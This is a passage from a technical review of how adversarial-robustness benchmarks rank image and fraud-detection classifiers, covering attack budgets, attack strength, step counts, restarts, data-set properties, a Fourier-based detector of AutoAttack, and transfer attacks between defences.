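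$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}}\rho(\varepsilon;f)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}}\rho_{\text{def}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{def}}$ is the budget at which the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. The area under such a curve equals the mean of the distances, so the index is a defence's mean distance divided by the frontier's.

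Suppose that on three images, in units of 1/255, defence A has distances of 9, 9 and 0, and defence B has 7, 7 and 7. The frontier has 9, 9 and 7, which add up to 25, so A scores 18/25, or 72%, and B scores 21/25, or 84%. At a perturbation size of 8/255, however, A gets two of the three images right and B gets none.

C6, an ℓ∞-trained network from Gowal and colleagues, is a real example of such a disagreement. It ranks third under AutoAttack at 8/255 with 66.5%, behind C4 and C19, which both have 67.8%. On the ℓ∞ index it ranks first with 87.7%, ahead of C4 (83.8%) and C19 (83.7%).

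C6's curve is lower than those of C4 and C19 at 8/255 but encloses a larger area, so it must be higher at other budgets and cross both curves. Scionis and colleagues report seeing only one ℓ∞ pair cross beyond the reference budget, I1 and I3 on ImageNet. That is hard to reconcile with C6's larger area unless its curve is higher than those of C4 and C19 at some budgets below 8/255.

In ℓ2, C6 falls to 16th on the index. The table shows how far other CIFAR-10 defences move between norms.

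| Defence | Norm used in training | Rank in ℓ0 | Rank in ℓ1 | Rank in ℓ2 | Rank in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

C10 and C11 are the most direct comparison, because both are ResNet-18 networks from the same paper and differ in the norm they were trained against. C11 is far ahead in three norms, but a benchmark that tested only ℓ∞ would rank C10 higher. C9 was trained against three norms at once and still ranks 15th in one of them.

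The ImageNet ranks are much more consistent. All ten ImageNet defences were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and the same five fill the top half in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. Four of those five also rank first to fourth in ℓ∞. In ℓ0, the fifth-placed defence has an index of 63.5% and the sixth has 21.3%, so there is a wide gap between the two groups.

### Measuring whether the attack was strong enough

A defence may rank low only because it was tested against a better attack than its rivals were. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) developed the measure of attack strength that *Adversarial Frontiers* uses to build its ensembles. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models and stopped each attack after 2,000 queries per image.

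For one model, let $c$ be its clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the attack frontier reduces its accuracy to zero. Let $A_a$ be the area under the curve that attack $a$ produces up to $\varepsilon_0$, and $A_*$ the area under the frontier's curve. The attack's local optimality is

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{c\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}$$

The product $c\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area that would remain if the attack never succeeded. Take a model with 90% clean accuracy and a frontier that reaches zero at 20/255. In units of 1/255, the product is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the frontier leaves an area of 8 and the attack leaves 9, the attack scores (18 − 9)/(18 − 8), or 90%. An attack that fails on every image scores zero, and one that matches the frontier everywhere scores 100%. Global optimality is the average of these scores over several models.

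No attack reached 100%. In ℓ∞, targeted APGD scored highest on both data sets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. AutoAttack already includes a targeted version of APGD. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the best attacks reached only 92.9%, which leaves more room for a combination of attacks to improve on any single one.

A high optimality score cannot rule out adversarial examples that every attack in the pool misses, because the frontier misses them too and no attack's score falls. Evaluators can use the measure to identify attacks that are weak compared with known alternatives, which is often the more pressing problem.

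### Number of steps

Adding attack steps matters greatly for some models and hardly at all for others. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 undefended pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into features for another program to use. They trained a linear classifier on top of each encoder and ran PGD with 10 steps and then with 200, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. They counted an image as lost when its correct class no longer scored higher than the class that had been its closest rival before the attack.

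ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, kept 60.1% of its correct answers after 10 attack steps and 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer, lost only 2.0 points. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points. Accuracy after 10 steps did not predict how much an encoder would lose by 200 steps (rank correlation −0.006).

Another measure from the same short attack predicted the later loss far better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Huang and colleagues calculated how much more ten steps reduced the gap between the correct class and its rival than one step did, scaled by the slope of that gap at the original image. An evaluator who could run the 200-step attack on only 11 encoders would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones by using this measure to choose them, but only five by choosing the encoders with the highest accuracy. The longer attack took about 19 times as much computing time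 as the short one, so running it on fewer encoders saves considerable time.

Huang and colleagues also tested four adversarially trained encoders, whose accuracy under attack did not fall when the number of steps rose from 10 to 200. This is reassuring for leaderboards, where most entries used adversarial training, but the small attack budget weakens the evidence. The budget was a twelfth of the 3.0 that *Adversarial Frontiers* uses for ImageNet in ℓ2, and if a model's nearest error lies far beyond the budget, adding steps will not make the attack succeed.

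*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a similar result at the usual perturbation budget. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack fell from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps without restarts.

The number of iterations can also change which attack is stronger. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared the ACG attack with a modified version, ReACG. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ReACG found more adversarial examples with up to about 200 iterations, and ACG found more from 400 onwards. On ImageNet, ReACG found more throughout. Benchmark designers who choose an attack after a short trial may therefore choose the wrong one for a long run.

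Tests of safeguards on language models have a similar problem. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that two test methods swapped ranks when the number and arrangement of permitted attempts changed.

### Step size

A badly chosen step size can make a multi-step attack weaker than a one-step attack. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this for cybersecurity classifiers that use tabular data. Ten-step PGD was weakest at a step size of 0.01, the conventional choice in that setting, and overtook the one-step attack only at 0.05 or more. Part of the reason is that ten steps of 0.01 can change a value by at most 0.1, so the attack cannot use all of a larger budget, while a one-step attack moves the full distance at once.

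APGD adjusts its step size during the run, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one. Croce and Hein compared it with versions of PGD that used three fixed step sizes, with 100 iterations and five restarts. APGD reached the lowest robust accuracy on 36 of 49 models with cross-entropy loss, and on 42 with a loss based on the difference between output scores. An evaluator who tunes the step size for one particular model can therefore still do slightly better in some cases. In *AttackBench*, none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

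### Restarts

A restart runs the attack again from another random point near the image, and the image counts as broken if any run succeeds. Extra restarts can only lower measured accuracy, but the effect of each additional restart shrinks quickly. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that raising the number of restarts from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by about 0.2%. The accuracy of the pre-trained model mentioned above fell 4 points to 52.9% when an outside evaluator used 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each. That test covered only 1,000 images, so chance in the choice of images may account for some of the drop.

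The 12,000-query ensemble for ℓ∞ in *Adversarial Frontiers* shows the same pattern on newer models. The greedy procedure spent 8,700 of those queries on restarts. Going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised average optimality on the 13 test defences only from 99.29% to 99.57%.

Under a fixed query limit, restarts can make an attack much worse. Cinà and colleagues found that the original code for APGD reached 90.9% global optimality in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, while the version in the public library ART reached about 26%. ART's version ran five random starts by default, while the original ran one. The extra starts used up queries at one perturbation budget, so the attack hit the limit before it had tried smaller ones. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) had suggested tuning the step size and the loss with a single start, then using the remaining computing time for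 restarts.

### Loss function

Different versions of the same attack can also use different losses. The original APGD code used cross-entropy, and the version in the AdvLib library used a ratio of score differences like the one in AutoAttack. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, *AttackBench* gave the original a global optimality of 39.1% and the AdvLib version 97%. In ℓ2 the scores were 36.2% and 95.9%.

The two versions may also differ in other parts of their code, so the loss may not explain the whole gap. Croce and Hein's test of the defence whose robust accuracy fell to zero gives clearer evidence, because they changed only the loss.

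### Where AutoAttack and the reference budget hold up

AutoAttack is still a strong attack at the budget it was built for. *Adversarial Frontiers* compared it with the 12,000-query ensembles on the 13 test defences. At the ℓ∞ reference budgets, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on only five defences, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. It also needed fewer than 7,000 queries per image. A different attack would give almost the same scores, so if an ℓ∞ ranking at 8/255 misleads, the cause is the choice of a single budget.

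AutoAttack also does well over the whole ℓ∞ curve, with an average optimality of about 99.2% on those 13 defences. The ensembles average 99.6%, but they have an advantage because their own pool defines the frontier.

In ℓ2, by contrast, the ensembles were at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 test defences and lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. The largest gaps were on ImageNet, where I3's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5% at a budget of 3.0. AutoAttack can therefore somewhat overestimate robust accuracy in ℓ2 even at its own reference budget, at least for models trained against ℓ∞.

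Using a single budget also distorts the ℓ∞ ranking less than the count of rank changes suggests. Among the 17 CIFAR-10 defences with any accuracy left at 8/255, the order at that budget nearly matches the order on the index. On the index, C6 moves from third to first, C17 overtakes C20, and two tied pairs separate (C4 and C19, and C8 and C9). The other defences keep their relative order. For these models, the usual ranking would seldom have misled someone who used it as a rough guide to ℓ∞ robustness, though headlines would report the change in first place.

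One weakness of the index is that its scores depend on which defences are in the pool. A new defence that is unusually robust on some images raises the frontier and lowers the other defences' percentages, although their order would not change because they all share the same denominator. Including the classifier that always predicts "horse" would also break the calculation, because its infinite margins would keep the frontier from reaching zero.

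The attacks behind the index all use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their results are unreliable for defences that obscure gradients or contain steps with no useful gradients. AutoAttack partly guards against this problem by including Square Attack, which needs only the model's output scores. Until the pool includes a similar attack, a defence could get a high index by making gradients useless.

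To save computation, the paper also proposes rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because further queries can only lower the new defence's curve. C9 fails against C6 in this way in ℓ∞. The rule reliably predicts the result of the full 12,000-query test, but it does not prove that the new defence is less robust, since a better attack might lower the established defence's curve further.

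Like the mean margin, the index counts resistance to alterations larger than any plausible attacker would make. Someone with good reason to expect ℓ∞ alterations of at most 8/255 should choose C4 or C19 over C6, even though C6 ranks first on the index.

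## Experiments that vary the images

The best clean accuracies on MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ by less than three percentage points, but accuracies under attack differ far more. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) points out that the same adversarial training gives 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 but only 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even though the CIFAR-10 budget is nearly ten times smaller.

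Switching data sets changes several things at once: the number of pixels, the number of classes and how alike they look, the brightness and texture of the images, and the preprocessing. Each of these can change robust accuracy even when the budget stays fixed.

### How close the classes are

Risse and colleagues argue that whether a budget is small or large depends on the distances between classes. To measure those distances, they searched several data sets for the closest images with different labels.

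| Data set | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Half of it, in steps of 1/255 | Smallest ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 112 | 3.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 46 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 34 | 3.61 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.27 | 34 | 5.24 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 9 | 0.90 |

The third column matters because of the midpoint between two pictures. If two pictures with different labels lie a distance $d$ apart, their midpoint is $d/2$ from each. A classifier can give the midpoint only one label, so at any budget of $d/2$ or more, an attacker can make it err on at least one of the two pictures. Risse and colleagues say that robustness must start to reduce accuracy at the full distance, about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. By the midpoint argument, the reduction starts at half that distance.

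At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a perfect score is possible on every data set in the table, though only just for traffic signs. In ℓ2, someone might well use the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 for traffic signs too, because the images in both data sets have the same size in this test. A perfect score on traffic signs would then be impossible, because 0.5 is more than half the smallest traffic-sign distance, although it is less than a sixth of the smallest CIFAR-10 distance.

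However, the smallest distance describes only one pair among thousands of pictures. Some traffic signs are 0.62 away from the nearest sign of another class, so the average sign may be much easier to defend than the table suggests. The distances also explain only part of the differences in robustness. Based on them, Risse and colleagues expected less robustness on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST, but they did not expect a gap of the size they measured.

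The distances also don't prove that a picture's label is still correct after an alteration of 8/255. A picture could stop looking like a horse long before it matches an existing picture of a deer. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) assume in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the most likely label stays the same everywhere within the budget, and they note that the field widely accepts this. Testing the assumption would require people to label altered pictures, which the paper doesn't do.

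Pang and colleagues are concerned with a subtler change. Suppose that 90% of people would call a picture a horse, but only 70% would after an alteration. "Horse" is still the right answer, yet ordinary adversarial training pushes the model to be as confident about the altered picture as about the original. The researchers expect this mismatch to be larger on more complex data sets, although they can't compute it for real pictures. If they are right, the same training method is at a greater disadvantage on some data sets than on others.

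### How many classes there are

More classes give the attacker more ways to succeed. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for maples and oaks, so an alteration that changes the classifier's prediction from "maple" to "oak" counts as an error. If someone merged the two classes into "tree" and left the classifier unchanged, that alteration would no longer count. Merging classes can therefore raise a classifier's robust accuracy but cannot lower it.

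Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 nearly isolates this effect, because their images have the same size and similar subjects. Pang and colleagues list a large WideResNet that scores 63.74% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the same method and architecture score 33.65% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy also falls, from 88.57% to 63.99%, so some of the loss is not caused by the attack. CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training images per class.

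### Brightness, contrast and texture

How robust a classifier can be depends heavily on how the pixel values are distributed. Ding and colleagues calculate that if images were random noise, with ten equally common classes and perfect clean accuracy, at least 94% of them would have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. On real CIFAR-10 images, MeanSparse keeps 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to the same size.

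Ding and colleagues tested this by changing the pictures while keeping their meaning. One of their changes, saturation, pushes every pixel value $x$ away from mid-grey and towards 0 or 1:

$$\hat x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

At $p=2$ the image is unchanged. At $p=16$, pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 become about 0.09 and 0.91, so the difference between them grows from 0.2 to 0.82 while the attacker's budget stays at 0.031. At $p=1$ the same values become 0.48 and 0.52, close enough that an attacker who changes both can reverse which is brighter.

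The researchers retrained a network on each version of CIFAR-10 and tested it on that version. Robust accuracy was 33.0% at $p=1$, 43.2% at $p=2$ and 79.7% at $p=16$. Between $p=2$ and $p=16$, the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Networks with ordinary training had almost the same clean accuracy over that range, so the task had not become much easier or harder.

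These robust accuracies come from PGD with only ten steps, and a stronger attack would probably lower them. The evidence for black-and-white pictures is firmer. When Ding and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1, they trained a network with 97.65% clean accuracy and a certificate that its robust error was at most 3.00%. On the original digits, the same method could only certify a robust error of at most 37.70%. Rounded digits are easier to defend because if every true value is 0 or 1 and the attacker can change it by at most 0.3, rounding again restores the picture exactly.

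Texture has a similar effect. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training gave 81.2% clean accuracy and 65.3% robust accuracy. On a version that showed only the outlines of the clothes, it gave 87.2% clean accuracy and 86.6% robust accuracy. An ordinary network, however, had lower clean accuracy on the outlines (88.3%) than on the original pictures (92.7%). A benchmark designer who used an ordinary network's clean accuracy to choose the harder data set would therefore pick the outlines, which are an easier test of robustness.

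Saturation and outlines are drastic edits, but brightness varies between cameras and times of day. Ding and colleagues brightened and darkened CIFAR-10 by raising each pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4. The clean accuracy of normally trained networks hardly changed, but both the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. The same defence could therefore score quite differently on two sets of photographs of the same objects taken in different light.

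The cause is only partly clear. Saturation increases the distances between classes, and in these experiments larger distances generally went with higher robustness. But when Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original and black-and-white MNIST digits until their distances between classes matched those of blurred digits, the networks still differed in robustness. At a distance of 7.12, resilience under attack was 91.3% for blurred digits, 94.6% for the originals and 98.6% for black-and-white ones. Letting the attack move pixels outside the valid range made no important difference, which counts against another possible explanation, that pixels already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction.

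### Resolution

More pixels mean more values for the attacker to change. Ding and colleagues give an extreme example in which every pixel value is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the label depends only on whether the first value exceeds one half, the best classifier has a robust error of $2\varepsilon$, or 6.3% at 8/255. If it depends on whether the average of all $d$ values exceeds one half, the robust error is at least

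$$1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

This is 92% for a colour picture 32 pixels wide and 98% for one 64 pixels wide. The average of so many random values is almost always very close to one half, and an attacker who shifts every value by ε also shifts the average by ε.

Because pixels in real images are not independent, higher resolution does not necessarily help the attacker. Suppose an image is enlarged by turning each pixel into a block of four identical ones. A classifier can average each block and proceed as before. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes each average by at most ε, so the classifier is exactly as robust in ℓ∞ as it was on the original image. In ℓ2 it withstands perturbations twice as large, because enlarging the images doubles the distances between them. A perturbation of fixed size can therefore be easier to withstand at higher resolution in ℓ2 but equally hard in ℓ∞. The extra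 detail in a real high-resolution photograph could make the classifier more or less robust.

### A detector that catches AutoAttack

A 2021 paper by Peter Lorenz and colleagues, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argues that AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255 alters images so strongly that a simple detector catches nearly all of them, and that detection gets easier as images get larger. It concludes that results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to practical applications.

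Lorenz and colleagues trained undefended WideResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits that they sorted by hair colour. They shrank the ImageNet pictures and the portraits to 32, 64 and 128 pixels. They attacked each network with FGSM, BIM, PGD, AutoAttack, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. FGSM, BIM and PGD try to increase the network's error as much as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the alteration. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for a small alteration that changes the label.

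The detector applies a Fourier transform, which splits a picture into patterns of different fineness and measures the strength of each. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then learns to tell altered pictures from clean ones by these strengths. One version of the detector sees only the picture. Another also uses the network's internal signals. The paper's measure, attack success under detection, is

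$$\text{share of pictures that fool the network}\times\text{share of altered pictures that the detector misses}$$

The table gives this measure, in per cent, for the detector that sees only the picture.

| Data set | PGD | AutoAttack | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.3 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.0 | 10.3 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 11.7 | 11.0 | 53.0 | 48.3 |
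| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 4.3 | 4.3 | 48.3 | 46.0 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | 2.7 | 0.7 | 51.7 | 41.3 |
| CelebA-HQ, 32 pixels | 27.9 | 21.7 | 52.0 | 52.3 |
| CelebA-HQ, 64 pixels | 4.7 | 5.7 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| CelebA-HQ, 128 pixels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.7 | 49.0 |

The contrast with DeepFool is large on every data set. A score near 50% means the detector does about as well as random guessing. On CIFAR-10 it missed 53% of the DeepFool images. Judging by its F1 score, which combines missed attacks with false alarms, it also flagged about 42% of the clean images.

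False alarms weaken the finding on resolution because the measure doesn't count them. A detector that flagged every picture would reduce every attack's score to zero. For AutoAttack on ImageNet, the F1 scores imply that the detector flagged about 34% of clean pictures at 32 pixels and 39% at 64, which would make it of little use in practice. The fall in the attack's score from 11.0% to 4.3% therefore came mostly from the detector flagging pictures more often. Its overall accuracy was about 78% at both sizes and rose to 83% only at 128 pixels.

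The size of the alteration explains much of the rest. A tiny change is usually enough to fool an undefended network. DeepFool stops at about that point, while AutoAttack uses most of its 8/255 budget. Lorenz and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at smaller budgets. At 1/255 it still fooled the ImageNet networks on more than 99% of pictures, and its success under detection rose to 48.8%, 54.6% and 47.3% at the three image resolutions. These rates were close to DeepFool's and no longer fell as resolution increased. The detector with access to internal signals still caught most of these attacks, leaving a success rate of about 6%. Smaller budgets also never brought AutoAttack near DeepFool on CIFAR-10, because at 1/255 it fooled the network only 56% of the time.

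None of the six attacks was designed to evade the detector. Lorenz and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each attack, using examples of that attack. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for images that fool both it and the network. Without a test of such an attack, the scores measure only how easy these attacks are to detect when nobody tries to hide them.

AutoAttack is designed to find the worst error within the budget, and a conspicuous adversarial example is still an error. The experiment also can't show how defences rank, because it included no defended classifier. DeepFool would have to make larger changes to fool adversarially trained networks, and might then become easier to detect as well. The paper does show that an attacker needs far less than 8/255 to fool an undefended network, which is a fair objection to treating that budget as typical of real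 attacks.

Pang and colleagues, whose models ranked near the top of RobustBench, replied briefly in an appendix. They acknowledged the argument about detection, but answered that RobustBench is widely recognised, challenging and often updated, so a top rank there is compelling evidence for a method. They did not address whether the benchmark's attack is realistic, and they ran no experiment on the question.

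### Preprocessing

Preprocessing can change what an attack budget means. Many programs standardise pixel values by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 after this step is a change of 2/255 in the original image. Two papers could therefore both report a budget of 8/255, but the one that measures it before standardising would allow changes four times as large as the one that measures it after.

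Resizing and cropping also matter. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, which can cancel part of an alteration made at full size, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who alters the picture after it has been shrunk.

RobustBench corrected a mistake of this kind in 2022. Besides its rankings under attack, it ranks ImageNet classifiers by their accuracy on pictures with noise, blur and other corruptions. According to the project's change log, the evaluation had been enlarging these pictures to 256 pixels and then cropping them to the central 224, although they were already 224 pixels wide. Removing this step swapped the first two entries, which were probably already close in accuracy.

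### Different data, different best attack

The choice of data also affects which attack works best. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) split eight known attacks into interchangeable components, such as the loss, the optimiser and the use of random starts. They recombined these into 576 attacks, 568 of them new, and ran them on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and four security data sets (two on network intrusions, one on phishing websites and one on malware).

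They ranked the attacks on each data set by how closely each one matched the best result of the whole pool across budgets, much as *AttackBench* later did. In ℓ∞, the rankings for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were almost the same, as were those for the two intrusion data sets. The CIFAR-10 ranking did not carry over to any other data set in any norm.

Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to the size of CIFAR-10's images, which have 3,072 values each, compared with 784 in the next largest data set. That is plausible, but CIFAR-10 was also the only data set with colour photographs, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The attack rankings also depended on how the network was trained. On MNIST in ℓ2, the ten best attacks against an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against an adversarially trained one.

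An attack tuned on CIFAR-10 may therefore search poorly on other data, making the defences there look more robust than they are. AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining four attacks. Cinà and colleagues found that targeted APGD was the strongest ℓ∞ attack on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the best attack may vary less between photograph datasets than these results suggest.

### Whether defences change places

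Between similar image datasets, defences' scores change a great deal but their order hardly changes. Pang and colleagues report AutoAttack results on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for eight combinations of training method and architecture. Robust accuracy ranges from 56.17% to 63.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.86% to 33.65% on CIFAR-100. The eight rank in the same order on both datasets, even though some adjacent scores differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point. This agreement is less surprising because six of the eight are variants of one training recipe.

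Models also mostly keep their ranking when the same models are tested on different images. Croce and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on variants of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OODRobustBench*, tested this on a much larger scale, with 706 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and many kinds of shift, including corrupted images and unfamiliar backgrounds. They describe the relation between robustness on the original and the shifted data as almost perfectly linear.

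This is good evidence for standard tests, because a quick evaluation on familiar pictures predicts much of the result of a more laborious one. It is weaker evidence about the top of a leaderboard, where first and third place are often less than a point apart. A line through 706 models that range from fragile to robust can fit very well even if individual models miss it by a point. The shifted pictures also keep the original classes, so they are a much milder change than a move to medical scans or satellite images.

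The scores themselves drop on shifted images. Using the same straight line, *OODRobustBench* predicts that existing training methods are unlikely to reach high robustness on such images, however well they do on the originals. A leaderboard score therefore overstates the accuracy to expect in use.

### Fraud detection as a comparison

Data sets can differ even more outside images. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran one attack, a ten-step version of APGD, against small neural networks trained on four financial data sets. They used a single ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, measured after standardising the numerical fields. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model ranks the rare frauds above the many honest records.

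| Data set | No attack | Unrestricted attack | Attack limited to valid, changeable fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card fraud | 0.683 | 0.598 | not tested |
| IEEE-CIS, online fraud | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 |
| LCLD, loan default | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov, simulated card fraud | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 |

The unrestricted attack reduced performance by 12.5% on CCFD and 99.1% on Sparkov. The CCFD figure is very uncertain because each test included only about ten frauds. Frauds make up just 0.17% of CCFD's records, and Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of the data and tested on a fifth of that. Across three runs, the score under attack had a standard deviation of 0.262, three times the drop.

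The second figure is reliable as a measurement, but it describes an attack that could not happen, because none of the altered Sparkov records was valid. A category such as the type of purchase is stored as a row of 0s with a single 1. The attack turned these into fractions, which would make a purchase partly groceries and partly petrol. When the attack had to produce valid records and could change only the fields that a fraudster controls, the drop shrank from 99.1% to 20% on Sparkov and from 82.6% to about 5% on IEEE-CIS, but stayed at 66% on the loan data. The realistic attack therefore changed which data set looked most fragile.

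However, the realistic attack may be too weak. After each step, it resets every category to the option with the largest value. With a budget of 0.1, that is always the original option, so the attack never changes a category, even though a real fraudster could change one by buying something else.

The ranking of defences did change between data sets here, though the best defence was fairly stable. Under the limited attack, adversarial training came first on all three data sets, scoring 0.453 on IEEE-CIS, 0.316 on the loan data and 0.577 on Sparkov. An ensemble that averages the predictions of three different kinds of model came last on IEEE-CIS, with 0.030, and on Sparkov, with 0.093. On CCFD the ensemble came first with 0.794, and adversarial training scored slightly below no defence at all. But CCFD has about ten frauds per test, and because its fields are anonymised, Zeng and colleagues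 had to use the unrestricted attack there. The reversed order could come from the data, the different attack or chance.

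## Experiments that try attacks made for one defence on another

Researchers have run transfer tests, which try adversarial examples made for one defence on another, for two purposes. Some used them instead of a direct attack to score a defence, which usually makes the defence look too robust. Others needed them to find out how much damage an attacker can do without knowing which defence is running, and whether a defender could gain by keeping several defences and switching between them.

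### Borrowed attacks as a score

A transfer attack tries one altered version of each image. If that version doesn't fool the model, another allowed alteration still may, so the resulting upper bound on robust accuracy is usually much looser than one from a direct attack.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, give figures that show how loose this is. Their method, AutoAE, builds an attack ensemble with a greedy procedure like the one *Adversarial Frontiers* later used. They compared it with AutoAttack and with CAA, which searches for a separate sequence of attacks for each defence. The comparison included a transfer test among three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, on all 10,000 test images. The networks were Semi-Adv, which trains on extra unlabelled images; MMA, which uses Ding and colleagues' method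 of matching each training budget to the image's margin; and LBGAT, which uses a 2021 variant of adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy of the network in the second column.

| Attack made on | Tested on | Clean | AutoAttack | CAA | AutoAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBGAT | Semi-Adv | 89.69% | 76.13% | 80.23% | 74.93% |
| MMA | Semi-Adv | 89.69% | 83.58% | 84.99% | 82.52% |
| Semi-Adv | LBGAT | 88.22% | 71.95% | 74.72% | 70.78% |
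| MMA | LBGAT | 88.22% | 80.00% | 82.28% | 78.78% |
| Semi-Adv | MMA | 84.36% | 71.79% | 72.96% | 70.61% |
| LBGAT | MMA | 84.36% | 70.11% | 71.78% | 68.53% |

AutoAttack reduces Semi-Adv's accuracy to 59.53% when it attacks the network directly. Testing Semi-Adv only on examples made to attack LBGAT would give an accuracy of 76.13%, nearly 17 points too high, and using only those made to attack MMA would give a figure 24 points too high. All three networks use some form of adversarial training, so one might have expected them to share more weaknesses.

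The attack that is strongest against one defence does not always transfer best to another. CAA lowers Semi-Adv's accuracy to 59.38%, slightly further than AutoAttack does. But when the examples made against Semi-Adv are tried on LBGAT, LBGAT's accuracy is almost three points higher on CAA's examples than on AutoAttack's. CAA tunes its attacks to one defence, and some of that tuning probably has no effect on another.

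Attacks made on other models are still worth running alongside attacks made on the defence itself, because they can expose a defence that only makes its gradients useless, as they did with the RobustBench entry that had a block of differential equations. DEEPSEC made the mistake of relying on them alone when it reused attacks made on undefended models.

### The 2017 competition

A contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, was an early exception to testing each defence separately. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that a new defence may look good only because nobody has tried the right attack, and that its inventors are badly placed to find that attack. The organisers therefore had some teams submit attacks and others submit defences, and ran every attack on every defence.

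The competition's organisers collected new photographs that fitted the ImageNet classes, so that nobody could have already tuned a method to them. They gave competitors 1,000 of these for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final test. They scored each attack by how often it fooled the defences, and each defence by how many altered pictures it classified correctly.

This scoring added up results over all the attacks instead of taking the worst case, so a defence that withstood all but one could score very well, even though a real attacker would use the one that worked. Scores also depended on who else had entered.

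The winning defence removed noise from each picture before classifying it. Kurakin and colleagues report that defences of this type fail when the attacker knows about them, so the winner's success was limited to attackers who did not. The contest was a fair test against such attackers, and a harder one than most defences had faced, but its ranking could not show which defence would survive an attack aimed directly at it. The contest also had a deadline, and Croce and colleagues point out that such a contest can identify only the best defences of its time.

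### Nine defences and each other's attacks

In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) made a separate attack for each of nine CIFAR-10 defences and tried it on the other eight. Three of the defences were versions of BaRT, which applies random transformations to a picture before classifying it. Two others, a ResNet and a vision transformer, used friendly adversarial training (FAT), which stops altering a training example as soon as it fools the model.

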